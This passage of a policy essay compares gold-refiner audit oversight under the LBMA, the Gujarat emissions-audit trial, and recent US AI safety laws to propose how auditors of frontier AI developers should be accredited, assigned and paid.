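Campaigners had complained about the auditors for years. In RAID's *Concerns that LBMA’s Responsible Sourcing Programme fails to curtail human rights abuse* (2021), five groups argued that auditors had too much discretion over what evidence to gather. Some audit firms also did other lucrative work for the same refiners, and SwissAid had documented cases of key staff taking jobs with former clients. The groups wanted the LBMA to publish detailed findings, without which outsiders can hardly judge how careful an audit was.

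One of their examples concerned the refiner Valcambi. Global Witness and SwissAid alleged that it had bought gold from Kaloti, a trader in the United Arab Emirates that they linked to conflict gold from Sudan. Valcambi replied that it had stopped dealing with Kaloti in November 2019 and had never sourced material from Sudan. A special audit found no failures, on the grounds that Valcambi's report "described fairly the activities undertaken during the year". The campaigners were not satisfied, since a company can fairly describe inadequate checks.

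In its reply, the LBMA (2021) conceded that no programme was perfect and said it was revising its guidance for refiners and auditors. In RAID's *Concerns that LBMA’s Responsible Sourcing Programme still fails to prevent human rights* (2024), eight groups welcomed slight improvements but still considered the audits poor. In one case they cited, Swiss government auditors found gaps in a refiner's checks that the LBMA's auditors had missed. The groups wanted auditors to consult civil society groups. They also wanted the LBMA to assign auditors to refiners and to cut the ten-year limit to four years.

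The LBMA answered that there were too few qualified auditors for faster rotation, and that a ten-year limit matched EU rules for financial audits. Faster rotation would not increase the number of audits, and 27 auditors for about 100 refiners is fewer than four refiners each. But some auditors can work only in certain countries, so a refiner might run out of eligible firms. Under the present rules, a firm must normally wait ten years before auditing the same refiner again. Two eligible firms can therefore alternate indefinitely under a ten-year limit, but a refiner would need four under a four-year limit.

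### What the European Commission saw

The European Commission has checked the LBMA's auditors more directly. The LBMA has twice applied for the Commission to recognise its sourcing scheme under EU law. Recognition makes it easier for importers to meet their legal duties. The Commission's contractor, Kumi Consulting, attended five audits for the first application and two for the second. The Commission's *Assessment for recognition of the supply chain due diligence scheme* (2025) describes some of the auditors as professional and careful, but others as superficial.

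At one of the first five audits, about 70% of the refiner's gold came from sister companies whose sourcing it had not examined, and the auditor did not object. Another auditor told the evaluator that a refiner's checks on high-risk suppliers were inadequate, but recorded this as a low-risk issue. At a large refinery with a complex supply chain, one person did most of the audit over two days, and the audit gave reasonable assurance. Other firms spent at least five times as many auditor days on audits that gave only limited assurance. The level of assurance is therefore a poor guide to how much work went into an audit, unless the auditor also reports the days spent.

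The LBMA had added several controls by the second assessment, but at one refiner they failed one after another. The LBMA's media search missed widely publicised articles about where the refiner got its gold, and its database of risky countries had large gaps. The auditor either never received the LBMA's briefing or ignored it, and accepted the refiner's statement that it did not buy from high-risk areas. The Compliance Panel put further questions to refiners, but some answers did not match what the evaluator had seen on site. The LBMA still passed the refiners without qualification. LBMA staff said the panel had never rejected an audit outright.

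The several checks gave less protection than they seemed to, because the later ones relied on information from the earlier ones. When the media search and the database turned up no problems, the panel had little reason to investigate further. The same could happen with AI audits if reviewers relied on the auditor's report alone.

The Commission found the controls well designed but ineffective in practice, and did not recognise the scheme. The LBMA (2025) announced the result as a score of 89% on the Commission's overarching principles. That is roughly the average of 100% for the LBMA's written standards and 79% for putting them into practice, and only the second reflects what auditors did.

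Seven audits are a small sample, and the LBMA has since made changes. Its *Advancing Transparency, Assurance and Engagement* (2025) reports two independent expert reviews, a revised toolkit for auditors and new requirements for monitoring their capability. The LBMA also planned to apply again in 2026. The Umicore case suggests that LBMA staff have become more willing to challenge an auditor, but only another round of outside observation would show whether the audits have improved.

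### What to copy for AI auditors

The LBMA has auditors submit a plan a month ahead, which may be its most useful idea for AI auditing and costs little. An AI auditor could tell the list keeper which models it would test, what access it had, who would do the work and for how many days. The list keeper could then object to a two-day audit of a large developer before it began. The list keeper would have to keep the details of the tests from the developer, which might otherwise prepare for them.

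The ban on auditing one's own designs also makes sense for AI. A firm that helped a developer write its safety framework or build its tests should not audit them soon afterwards. Because the field is so small, banning the whole firm might exclude the best-qualified auditor, so the list keeper could sometimes limit the ban to the people and subjects involved.

AI changes too quickly for a developer to keep the same audit firm for ten years. It would be better to change the lead auditor every three years, and the firm every five or six once there are enough firms. The first audit after a change should be thorough, as the LBMA requires, because a new auditor doesn't yet know where problems are likely.

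AI auditors should also give separate conclusions on whether a developer described its safety work accurately and whether that work was good enough. Otherwise a developer could advertise a clean audit of a report in which it admits to serious gaps.

### What two differing audits can show

An audit of how a refiner treats its suppliers cannot be checked against a reference value, as a test of a gold sample can. The same is true of an audit of a real AI model's safety. The best available substitute is a repeat audit, but it provides only a second opinion, which may also be wrong.

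A repeat audit is most informative when it finds something others can verify. Suppose the second auditor finds a prompt that makes a model write working malware, and other people get the same result from the preserved copy of the model. Then the flaw is real and the first auditor missed it, though not necessarily through carelessness.

Many findings are less clear-cut, and for these the value of a second opinion depends on how reliable both auditors are. Suppose a fifth of models have a certain flaw. Each auditor detects it in 70% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. The two auditors make their mistakes independently.

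| Result of the two audits | Chance that the model has the flaw |
|---|---|
| Both report the flaw | 92% |
| Only one reports it | 37% |
| Neither reports it | 3% |

If the auditors disagree, the flaw is probably absent, but the 37% chance that it is present is far too high to ignore, so the list keeper should have a third expert examine the evidence. A single clean report leaves an 8% chance of a flaw, and a second is reassuring because it can lower that chance further. But if both auditors use the same methods and always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 8%. A second audit is therefore worth more when it comes from a firm with different tools and a different background, even though its results are harder to compare.

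Two audits can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both auditors missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose the first auditor finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, of which six are the same. The second auditor found half of the flaws that the first one found. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the auditors found 16, so about four remain.

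This estimate is too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose a model has ten obvious flaws, each of which an auditor finds 90% of the time, and ten subtle ones, each of which an auditor finds 10% of the time. On average, each auditor finds ten flaws, about eight of which the other also finds, so the formula gives a total of about 12. Together the auditors would have found nearly that many, so they might think their work almost complete when about eight flaws remain undiscovered.

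On questions of judgement, such as whether a supplier is high-risk or how much help with cyberattacks a model may give, repeating the audit shows how far competent people differ, but not who is right. This helps the list keeper decide how much variation to tolerate.

The conditions of a repeat audit can also affect its result. Arche was working as part of an Incident Review, so it had reason to be stricter than usual. The LBMA also orders Special Assessments in response to things like press allegations, unusual data and tip-offs, so these assessments can't show how often ordinary audits go wrong. Repeating a random selection of audits would show how often that happens. An AI list keeper should not tell the second auditor what the first one found, or whether anyone suspects a problem. Both auditors should examine the same preserved model, with the same access and about as much time, or their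 results may differ for reasons other than skill.

Arche's report on Umicore came more than five months after the LBMA opened its review. In that time an AI developer might replace its model. A list keeper with serious doubts about an audit should therefore warn readers of the first report at once, without waiting for the second.

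## Deciding who keeps the list, who picks the auditor and who pays

The LBMA takes money from the firms it judges. Refiners pay it to apply for listing, and approved auditors pay a yearly fee towards the cost of monitoring and training them. It is also a trade association, so it promotes the market it polices, and the Referees who assay refiners' metal for it also compete with those refiners. The Good Delivery List works despite these conflicts of interest, mainly because the people who rely on it lose money when it is wrong. AI auditing has few people who would lose money in this way, so the designers of an AI list have to think harder about who runs it, who chooses each auditor and who pays the auditor.

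### Why the conflicts do little damage to purity

Suppose a 400-ounce bar is stamped 995.0 but has a fineness of only 990.0. The buyer has paid for 398 ounces of pure gold and received 396. A bank with 1,000 such bars is 2,000 ounces short, and may find out as soon as a customer melts one. Banks and vault operators are among the LBMA's members, so some of the pressure to remove a careless refiner comes from inside the association. A vault manager can also refuse a doubtful bar without waiting for the LBMA to act.

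The Referees' conflict of interest is also milder than it looks, because two of them test each applicant's bars without knowing whose they are. As a group, the Referees could still favour a harder entrance test, which would keep newcomers out. But they have to pass a retest themselves every three years, which gives them some reason to keep the standards realistic.

These protections don't extend to responsible sourcing. Gold from a mine where police shoot intruders weighs the same and sells for the same price as any other gold. The buyer loses nothing unless a journalist or campaigner traces the gold back to the mine. The people harmed live near the mine and have no dealings with the LBMA.

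Under the LBMA's terms for sourcing auditors, each auditor is solely responsible for its conclusions. The LBMA does not "warrant, audit or guarantee" them, and it tells third parties not to rely on it for them. An auditor must also compensate the LBMA for any claim that results from the auditor's negligence or misconduct, but the LBMA can recover only as much as the auditor's assets and insurance cover.

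### The Tanzanian claim against the LBMA

The High Court in London is considering whether people harmed at a mine can hold the certifier, the LBMA, liable. The families of two Tanzanian men allege that police guarding the North Mara gold mine unlawfully killed the men in 2019. The LBMA at first disputed the court's jurisdiction but later dropped that challenge, according to Leigh Day, the families' law firm. The trial opened on 14 October 2026 and closing arguments ended on 26 November. The court had not ruled by early December.

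The fullest account of the closing arguments is *‘Responsible gold’ on trial* (2026) by RAID, a campaign group that has long criticised the LBMA's programme. The families argued that the LBMA repeatedly certified an Indian-Swiss refiner, MMTC-PAMP, without properly examining where its gold came from. They also argued that the certificates discouraged others from acting. When journalists reported on abuses at the mine in 2019, Apple and other companies asked the LBMA for reassurance but did not contact the refiner or the mine. The LBMA replied that these enquiries were part of the companies' own checks, and that no such company had testified that a certificate discouraged it from acting.

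The LBMA's main defence is that it was too remote from the two men to owe them a duty of care. It did not control the police, and it described the international framework behind its guidance as voluntary. It called any protection for people at mines a "collateral benefit". The judge asked whether the case was really about what the LBMA had done rather than what it had failed to do. The distinction matters because English courts are much more reluctant to impose liability for failing to prevent harm by somebody else. The families' lawyers pointed to the LBMA's public statements about what its certificates meant.

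Neil Harby, the LBMA's chief technical officer, told the court that the scheme was meant to let buyers trust that gold "comes from a good source and it is ethical". The disclaimers of responsibility in the auditors' terms are hard to reconcile with that purpose. They are also part of a contract with auditors, which the families never signed, and the current version dates from six years after the deaths.

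A defeat could end the LBMA, whose lawyers said in court filings that it "could not withstand the resulting legal and financial exposures", according to Claims Journal's *Gold Body Accused of Enabling Deaths at Tanzanian Gold Mine* (2026). Another 30 people are waiting for the outcome. Leigh Day's *New allegations of killing and torture by security forces* (2026) reports that they allege killings, shootings and torture near the mine between December 2022 and March 2024. The law firm Mills & Reeve (2025) thought the case could affect certification schemes generally.

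Whatever the court decides, the keeper of an AI list should be careful about what it promises. It can defend a statement such as "This firm found 18 of 20 planted flaws in March", but saying "Models audited by this firm are safe" is much riskier because the keeper could not know it to be true.

### Who would play the buyer's part

Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be bystanders, like the people living near North Mara. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A company that uses a model to answer customers' emails would lose very little if the same model helped a stranger make a biological weapon. The company has good reason to care whether the model handles refunds correctly, but much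 less reason to care whether the safety auditor was thorough.

Investors have more at stake, since a disaster could wipe out the value of a developer's shares. But they also profit from early releases, and they cannot lose more than they put in. An insurer that has promised to pay the victims is most like the owner of a bad gold bar, since it would bear the loss. Democratic governments answer to the bystanders, but a government that wants the best AI for its army or economy may not welcome a critical audit.

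An official list might even weaken what little checking buyers do now. If the families' account of Apple's enquiries is right, companies relied on a certificate instead of inspecting the mine. A hospital might likewise stop asking a developer difficult questions once an accredited firm had signed a report. The list keeper can reduce this danger by requiring every report to state what the auditor did not examine, but it cannot ensure that buyers read that part.

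### The law in Illinois

Legislators have begun to give governments some of the buyer's role while leaving the choice of auditor to the developer. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act in early July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026; Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its audits start a year later and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

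Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to audit whether it has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports. One of those rules is that the developer must follow its own framework, and two competent auditors should agree on whether it has. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so the earliest audits will have little history to examine.

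Under the Act, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The audit provisions don't set up a list or licence, so the developer is the first to judge who is competent. If it chooses badly, the Attorney General could presumably treat that as a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also calls for audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier AI.

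Two details would make the auditor's work hard to check later. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove them from its premises, so a second firm could find it hard to establish what the first had looked at. The developer also redacts the report before publishing it and sends the state the redacted copy. Even on request, the Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted version, although the developer must describe and justify the redactions.

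Cooley, a law firm with many technology clients, warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing weak governance. A developer that takes this warning seriously has a reason to prefer an auditor who writes little down.

### The federal draft and its successor

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organisations to oversee frontier models, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which gives the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce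 for AI Security.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the current congressional term ends in early January 2027.

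The bill would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit, very similar to the one in Illinois, by a firm that need not be licensed. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

| | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act, upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years |
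| Main question | Did the developer comply? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | Commerce Department |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The developer |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| What the government gets | A redacted report from the developer | The full report, at the same time as the developer |
| Who reviews a disputed redaction | Nobody named | Commerce Department, within 30 days |

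Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time is a simple and valuable rule because the developer cannot press for changes before the government has read it. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, which is the repeat audit an AI list keeper most needs. If a verifier concluded that new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to report that conclusion.

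The standard would require a verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest firms could agree on every test result and still disagree about that, because the answer depends on how much they value a medical discovery against a small chance of mass death. The bill would have each applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods for the department's approval.

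Some of the grounds for losing a licence are sensible. The department would have to revoke a licence if technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete or if the firm had lost its independence. It would also have to revoke it if a model the firm had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the firm had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Applied literally, the last rule would eventually cost nearly every firm its licence, since even very good auditors miss some flaws. The regulations would need to add the test suggested earlier, whether a competent firm would have found the flaw.

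The bill's approach to liability is almost the opposite of the Tanzanian claim's. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small firms would dare to audit the most dangerous models. But the bill protects careless verifiers as much as careful ones, which leaves losing the licence as the main penalty for negligence. Limiting immunity to firms that had kept complete files and followed their approved plan would preserve more of the pressure to be careful.

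### Access inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest outside scrutiny so far depends on agreements with the developers, and neither law governs it. For its *Updated Review* of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report, METR used a version that included five passages Anthropic removed before publication. It also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence readers could not see.

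In October Anthropic went much further, giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It likened them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

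The comparison with bank examiners gives the developers too much credit. A bank cannot send its examiners away, because their powers come from the law. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and a company that disliked a report could let the arrangement lapse. METR relies on donations, so losing a fee is not its main worry. But an evaluator whose reputation depends on access to the leading companies could lose that access by offending them.

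Calling redaction "narrow" also understates its importance. In the November assessment described earlier, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company had a stake in that decision, and neither announcement describes an outside party to settle such disputes.

A list keeper could fill that gap without publishing secrets. One of its staff could read the full report on the developer's premises and say publicly whether the redactions change the overall impression. If the developer and the auditor disagreed about a passage, the keeper could decide within a fixed period, as the Commerce Department would under the federal bill. It could also require developers to give several months' notice before ending an auditor's access, and to explain why.

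### Four kinds of list keeper

An industry body could start soonest, because developers and auditors could agree on a list without waiting for a legislature, and the AI Evaluator Forum has already written minimum terms for evaluations. But it matters which part of the industry runs it. The LBMA's members include people who lose money on bad bars. An association of AI developers would be made up of the companies being audited, and an association of auditors would have reason to protect its founders from competition. A body led by insurers, large customers and universities would be closer to the LBMA, though they may not care enough to do the work.

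The Tanzanian claim also raises the practical worry that a small association with few assets might not survive a single judgment against it, or even the legal costs of winning. If it collapsed, every accreditation it had issued would be in doubt.

State offices have legal powers and public accountability. New York's bill would create one kind of accreditation, and Connecticut has put its consumer protection department in charge of approving verifiers for its pilot, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. But few states can pay for enough people who understand frontier models. If ten states kept separate lists, an auditor might also have to take ten entrance tests, and a firm removed by one state could keep working in the other nine. States could avoid this by sharing one test and recognising each other's suspensions. A national office would also avoid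 the duplication, but an administration that was friendly or hostile to a particular developer could do more damage through it.

National accreditation bodies already check laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. Britain's is UKAS, a nonprofit company and the only such body the government has appointed. These bodies have established procedures for complaints and appeals, and they recognise the work of their counterparts abroad, which would help auditors with international clients. They usually assess an organisation against a written international standard. That suits checks on management systems, but there is no comparable standard for deciding whether an auditor can find a hidden flaw in a frontier model. An accreditation body would need outside specialists to test auditors for that ability. It also charges the organisations it accredits, so it has the same conflict of interest over fees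 as the LBMA.

The fourth option is an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board. It inspects their files every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. It can fine firms and ban individuals. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members. A compulsory charge on listed companies and brokers provides most of its money, so an accounting firm cannot cut off its funding.

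This model fits AI auditing best because the board mainly reads the files of finished audits, where an AI auditor's shortcuts are most likely to show. It has two weaknesses. The board's inspectors rely on detailed accounting and auditing standards that took decades to develop, and an AI board would have to write its own while using them. Listed companies also still choose and pay their auditors, normally through a committee of independent directors, so the conflict of interest remains even though the board polices it.

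Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the federal bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. An AI board could insist on such records from its first day, since this requires no agreement about how to measure safety.

A reasonable arrangement would be a national board with a legal mandate, funded by a charge on developers, with a government AI institute making the test models. Until a legislature creates such a board, an industry body could run voluntary proficiency rounds and publish the methods. It should not call the results accreditation unless it can afford to inspect files and remove firms.

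### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Certain polluting plants there must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Normally, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

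The researchers chose about half of the plants at random for the new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff returned to some of the plants unannounced to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same audit firms did better under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants responded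 by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The trial is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can matter more than the auditor's character. But the researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from each. Random assignment and a central pool would be fairly easy to copy for AI, but the repeat measurements worked because a second engineer can measure the concentration of smoke. On many questions, a second AI auditor can provide only another opinion. If the checks produced most of the gain in Gujarat, the same reform would achieve much less in AI.

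### When the developer pays

The simplest design lets each developer choose and pay its auditor, as both the Illinois Act and the federal bill do. OpenAI's policy blueprint takes this approach too, according to Fathom, which considers it the weakest of the main proposals. Developers can pick a firm with the right specialists, negotiate security rules with people they trust, and start immediately. Competition may also encourage auditors to develop better tools, but only if developers want their flaws found.

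AI Frontiers argues that this freedom gives auditors a financial reason to go easy on their clients. As a rough illustration, the hypothetical nonprofit described earlier earns $6 million a year in fees, $3 million of it from one developer. Suppose a harsh report makes that developer 30 percentage points more likely to leave, and the nonprofit would need two years to replace it. The harsh report then costs the nonprofit an average of $1.8 million in fees. If the penalty for softening the report is a year's suspension, being discovered would cost it $6 million in fees, so softening pays unless the chance of discovery is above 30%. In the earlier example, where another firm repeats two audits out of ten and finds 70% of what the first one missed, the chance is 14%, so softening would pay.

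Many auditors would write the harsh report anyway, out of conscience or pride, but the auditors in Gujarat show the risk of relying on those motives. The federal bill's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't help either, because the auditor would still fear losing next year's contract.

Longer contracts would help protect an auditor that writes a harsh report. If a developer had to appoint an auditor for three years and could dismiss it only with the list keeper's consent, a harsh report in the first year would not lose the auditor any work until the three years were up. A committee of independent directors could appoint the auditor, as at listed companies. These measures are cheap and fit the laws already written, but the auditor would still want the contract renewed.

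### Pooled funds and random assignment

Under a pooled fund, an auditor's income does not depend on what it reports. Each developer pays in proportion to its size, and the list keeper uses the money to pay the auditors it assigns. According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy framework calls for pooled funding and for safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's own arrangement with METR works differently, because Anthropic itself chose METR.

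Cost is not a serious objection. A developer in the upper tier of the federal bill has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of at least $3.3 billion a year. Two AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each would cost about 0.06% of that. Even at ten times that price, they would cost about 0.6%.

Assigning auditors at random is harder when there are few of them. Suppose the list has five firms. Two have no biologists, and a third has just finished its maximum term with the developer. The developer then has an even chance of guessing which of the remaining two it will get. Random assignment would also send newcomers into a company every year, and they might spend months learning how its systems work. A draw every three years among the firms with the right specialists would be somewhat more predictable, but it would keep the main benefit, which is that the developer can neither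 choose nor drop its auditor.

Auditors with guaranteed work might also become lazy. Gujarat addressed this by paying for accuracy. An AI list keeper could instead give more assignments to firms that did well on the planted-flaw tests and whose findings held up in repeat audits. It shouldn't pay per flaw, because auditors would report trivial problems as serious ones.

The greatest danger of a pool is the power it gives the list keeper, which would decide who may audit, whom they audit and what they earn. Auditors might begin to write what the keeper wanted to hear. It would help to publish the rules of the draw and the reasons for any exception, and to have someone other than the keeper hear appeals. Developers may also object to giving a firm they didn't choose access to their most secret work. They should be able to reject an auditor over a specific conflict of interest or security failure,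 but not just because they prefer another.

### When the insurer pays

AI Frontiers prefers the alternative of mandatory liability insurance. A developer would have to buy cover for the harm its models might do, and the insurer would assess the risk with its own capital at stake. The insurer might employ its own auditors or hire accredited ones. Either way, the insurer would lose money if the audit were wrong, just as a gold buyer does. A good audit could also lower the developer's premium, which would reward safety in a way that a pass-or-fail result does not.

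However, the insurer's incentive covers only losses up to the policy limit. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year, while society's is $200 million. An extra audit that costs $15 million and leads to changes that halve the risk would cut society's expected loss by $100 million but the insurer's by only $5 million, so the insurer would have good reason not to pay for it.

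Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. One flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once, the kind of loss insurers try hardest to avoid. If the law made cover compulsory and few insurers offered it, those insurers would decide which developers could operate. With more insurers to choose from, developers could pick the one that asked the fewest questions, much as they might when choosing an auditor.

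Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as bad advice or leaked data, where claims would soon show which audits were any good. Fathom similarly favours voluntary verification for ordinary harm to people and property, with easier access to insurance as one reward, but would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks. It concedes that a competitive market of verifiers fits the voluntary part more naturally.

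For the catastrophic risks, a pooled fund with assigned auditors is the better choice, even though the evidence for it comes from air pollution audits. The change could be gradual, with the list keeper at first assigning and paying for only the repeat audits, perhaps two in every ten, while developers kept choosing their main auditors. If the assigned auditors found serious flaws much more often than the chosen ones had in the same models, that would be a strong reason to move the main audits into the pool as well.
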